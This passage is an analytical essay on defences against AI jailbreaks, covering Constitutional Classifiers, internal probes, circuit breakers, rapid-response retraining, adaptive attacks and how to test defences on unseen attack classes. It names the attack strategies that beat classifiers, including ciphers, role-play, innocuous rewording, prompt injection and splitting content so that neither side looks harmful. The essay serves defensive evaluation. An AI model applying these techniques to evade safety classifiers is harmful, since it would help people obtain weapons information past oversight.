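Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic trained such classifiers from a "constitution", a list in plain language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In the version for chemical weapons, explaining school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. The researchers turned the list into training data in four steps:

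1. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote requests in every category, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Software translated, reworded and disguised these examples, using known jailbreak techniques alone and in combination.
3. A language model read descriptions of known techniques and wrote further attacks, some of them long or spread over several messages.
4. The researchers added ordinary requests and answers, so that the classifiers would learn to let them through.

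They used the data to train two classifiers, both of them language models. One reads the user's input. The other reads only the answer, and after each token it estimates the chance that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set limit, the system cuts the answer off. It can't undo that decision, so the training gradually comes to judge the classifier by its highest estimate so far,

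$$\max_{\tau\le t}\ \sigma(z_\tau),$$

where $z_\tau$ is the raw score after token $\tau$ and $\sigma$ converts it into a probability. One false alarm early in a harmless answer then counts against the classifier for the rest of that answer.

The first version protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. To qualify, a jailbreak had to get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions.

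The best reports mostly involved rewording the questions to sound innocent, or drawing out replies that matched the grader's checklist because they were so long. Sharma and colleagues think many of these replies would have helped an attacker less than their scores suggest. But this version of the filter also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so the result mainly shows that a very strict filter is hard to beat.

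Willison was disappointed that the contest asked for a universal jailbreak, since one that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of a full answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. But real steps may not be independent, and an attacker could find the missing answers elsewhere.

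### Techniques left out of training

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The model blocked over 95% of a set of held-out jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them.

The closest thing to a published test on unseen classes used 5,681 attempts based on techniques that the researchers had not used to disguise the training examples. The set included some entirely new jailbreaks and some designed to beat classifiers. The classifier that checks answers did better on it than the one that checks inputs, as one would expect if a harmful answer is easier to recognise than an unfamiliar trick. Adding more kinds of disguise to the training data generally improved the results.

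The 95% figure may overstate how well the defence stops unfamiliar techniques. The people who built the defence also chose the techniques used to test it, so it was never tested on an idea that was new to them. They set the blocking limits using their own collection of jailbreak attempts, which may have inflated the score. The figure may also include familiar techniques, because Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same research, describes a test of 10,000 prompts that included many of the best-known attacks.

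Anthropic then opened the system to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another had found a borderline one.

The most successful strategies were ciphers and encodings, role-play, replacing telltale words with innocent ones, and prompt injection. All of these were familiar by 2025, and Anthropic had trained the classifiers on disguised text. The defence therefore had gaps within known classes, even though it had done well on techniques left out of its training. Participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough, an advantage a real attacker would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers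 unchanged all week, whereas in a real product it could have retrained them and investigated suspicious users.

### The successor

In a later round of testing, attackers beat the paired classifiers by making the request or the answer hard to recognise when read separately. But two of these attacks also lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. They then reduced the computation needed by checking all traffic with a small classifier and sending only suspicious exchanges to the full one.

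The table compares four versions. A serious break is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious breaks | Attempts | Computing cost, first system = 100 | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
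| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Internal probe first, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The new design clearly uses much less compute. The paper's abstract also presents the refusal rate as a dramatic improvement, but it compares 0.05% with the 0.38% in the original research. Compared with the older design as rebuilt for this study, the rate fell only from 0.073% to 0.05%.

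The gain in security is also less certain than the rates suggest. If the final system had been as weak as the first, its testers would have expected about 3.7 serious breaks in 198,000 attempts. The chance of finding one or none would then have been

$$e^{-3.7}(1+3.7)\approx 0.12.$$

Luck could therefore explain the difference, and the questions and payments also changed between rounds. Nobody found a universal jailbreak of the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. The bounty didn't produce one for the version in the third row either, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found one, with a lot of effort and automated tools. A bounty that ends without a winner therefore doesn't show that no universal jailbreak exists.

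These contests allowed any attack, so they could in principle have exposed a new class. But Cunningham and colleagues did not deliberately leave a class out of training. One of their automated tests used about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work was not in the training data, but these attackers may have used classes of attack that were.

### Defences inside the model

The probe in the last row of the table doesn't read text. While a model processes a conversation, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has read and written. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up:

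$$p_t=\sigma(w\cdot h_t+b),$$

where $h_t$ is the model's activations at token $t$, $w$ and $b$ are learned in training, and $p_t$ is the estimated chance that the exchange is harmful. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe costs almost nothing. In an example based on open models from Google, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

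A probe could be useful against unfamiliar disguises because the model has to understand a request to answer it, and its activations may carry some trace of the meaning however the user wrote the request. Small filters that can't read Base64 don't have access to that meaning. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of the probe and the separate classifiers were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, but they didn't test whether the probe catches a left-out class. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the two scores then get almost equal weight.

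Other methods change the model instead of monitoring it. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes training that redirects the internal representations behind harmful answers, so that the model can't continue producing them. This is meant to block harmful content whatever prompt led to it. The paper reports that the method was highly reliable against unseen attacks and lowered scores on ordinary tests of ability by less than 1%.

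### Quick repair from a few examples

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports that people publicly broke this defence within hours of its release. It concludes that developers should also plan for failure by watching for new jailbreaks and, as soon as they see one, blocking the rest of its class.

The researchers tested this on six attacks, including many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo and ciphers. The defender saw as few as one successful example of each. A language model then made up to 1,000 attempts to write similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests, and the researchers used these attacks to retrain a filter that reads the user's input. Retraining cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, averaged over GPT-4o and two small open models, with little increase in wrongly blocked requests. Without the generated attacks, the average success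 rate across all the tests was 12%, and with them it was about 1.3%.

The researchers also tried variants that the filter had not seen. For example, a filter that had learned from the Caesar cipher and ASCII codes was tested on Morse code, and one that had learned from many-shot prompts was tested on longer ones. The attacks' success rate fell by 93.6% on these variants. A method that needed less computation and searched for telltale patterns of characters did nearly as well on the original attacks but much worse on the variants, probably because it had learned the specific attacks better than the class they belonged to.

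Every variant still belonged to one of the six attacks. Peng and colleagues did not train the filter on five of them and test it on the sixth, so the results don't show that it would stop an unfamiliar class. The method also works only if the developer can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, so a new class will work until somebody notices it. That delay may be acceptable if an attacker needs weeks of help from the model, but the method is little use if a single answer can do the damage. Taking the model offline during the repair, as happened with Fable 5, prevents further attacks in the meantime, but it also leaves every other user without the model.

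### When the attacker goes second

Most published defences have low reported attack success rates, but these rates often come from tests on a fixed list of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 of these defences after studying how each one worked. The team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their programs proposed attacks, scored the results and revised the most promising attempts, with no tight limit on computing power.

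Only two of the 12 defences were against jailbreaks. The circuit breakers failed on 100% of the harmful requests, and RPO, which adds specially optimised text to the prompt to make the model refuse, failed on 98%. The other ten were against prompt injection. Two that try to keep the model's attention on the user's real task had let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but they let through over 95% of the adaptive ones. A third, which trains the model on examples of injection, let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

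Nasr and colleagues succeeded with existing attack ideas, which they adjusted to the defence. A low score on a fixed list of attacks can therefore be misleading even about known classes, and it is even weaker evidence about unknown ones. This largely undermines the circuit-breaker paper's claim about unseen attacks.

They also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked agents protected by some of the defences. The participants didn't know whether a defence was present, yet they beat every challenge. On a selected group of challenges, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. That compares one program with hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical participant did better than the program. The contest covered only prompt injection.

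The study is weaker evidence against Anthropic's classifiers, which were not among the 12. Most of the filters it tested were small models designed to detect injected instructions. An instruction to delete a file can be innocent or malicious depending on who wrote it, so a filter has little information to judge it by, whereas detailed instructions for a chemical weapon are harmful whoever asks for them. The search program also had access to each filter's confidence scores, which a commercial product would rarely reveal. But the public demonstration had already shown that determined people could beat Anthropic's system, though it took them many more hours.

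### A proof that some prompt will work

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a version of the claim, which Microsoft's red team also relied on, that a long enough prompt can draw out anything a model is capable of producing. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, $P_-$, and a well-behaved part, $P_+$:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+.$$

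The weight $\alpha$ is the share of the bad part before the model has read anything. Safety training can make it tiny. But a prompt changes the weights. Each sentence that the bad part would be more likely to write than the good part is evidence that the conversation is of the bad kind, and a model that continues text plausibly will shift towards that part. If each sentence adds at least $\beta$ to the logarithm of the odds on average, there is a prompt of about

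$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

sentences that brings the model's average behaviour within $\varepsilon$ of the bad part's level.

If $\alpha$ is one in a billion, $\beta$ is 5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the formula gives about five sentences. Safety training that made the bad part a thousand times rarer would add only $\ln(1000)/5$, or about 1.4 sentences. Generating $n$ answers and choosing the best-behaved one adds $\ln(n)/\beta$, which is also small.

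The result depends on strong assumptions. The bad part must have some initial weight, so the proof doesn't apply to a model that never learned the dangerous material. The bad part must also stay bad whatever the prompt, and each new sentence must add evidence that distinguishes it from the good part. Nobody can separate a real model into these parts to check the assumptions, so Wolf and colleagues used a copy of Llama 2 that they had trained to behave badly as a stand-in for the bad part. A few sentences of its writing were enough to make the ordinary Llama 2 behave badly too. But they tested for disagreeable behaviour, which is very different from accurate help with a weapon.

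The proof also covers only the model, with its weights fixed. The prompts it constructs are samples of bad behaviour, so a separate classifier might recognise and block them, or block the model's answer. The theorem is therefore a good reason to doubt that refusal training alone will ever be enough, but it doesn't rule out a system in which the same prompt has to get past both the model and a classifier.

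### What a convincing test would involve

To test a defence on unseen classes, researchers have to leave a whole class out of training, not just some of its prompts. They could train a classifier on every known class except ciphers, test it on ciphers, then do the same for each other class. They would need to remove the left-out class from every stage of the training data. They would also need to keep the rate of wrongly blocked requests the same each time, since a filter that blocks nearly everything will also block new attacks. Comparing each result with that of a classifier trained on all the classes would show how much the defence depends on having been trained on that class.

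The number of classes tested would limit the conclusion far more than the number of prompts. If a classifier blocked all five classes in this history without having trained on them, many new classes might still beat it. When a share $f$ of all new classes can beat a classifier, its chance of blocking all five is $(1-f)^5$, which is still 5% when $f$ is 45%. To be similarly confident that fewer than one new class in ten would get through, researchers would need the classifier to block 29 classes left out of its training. Thousands of prompts built from a few related techniques wouldn't justify the same confidence. The calculation also assumes that future classes will resemble past ones.

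Attackers should then get a chance to respond. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of the defence and making it easy for outsiders to try it. They point out that failing to break a defence never proves it secure, so it matters how hard the testers tried. A report should therefore state how much time, computing and access the attackers had, including any experts who worked outside the main contest, and how useful the answers that got through were.

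The hardest part of testing this is finding a class that the defence's makers didn't know about, but classes published later can provide one. A developer could store an unchanged copy of each classifier, together with the model it protects, and let an outside institute test both against every class published in the following years. The language model underlying the classifier would also have to predate the publication, because otherwise its training data might describe the attack.
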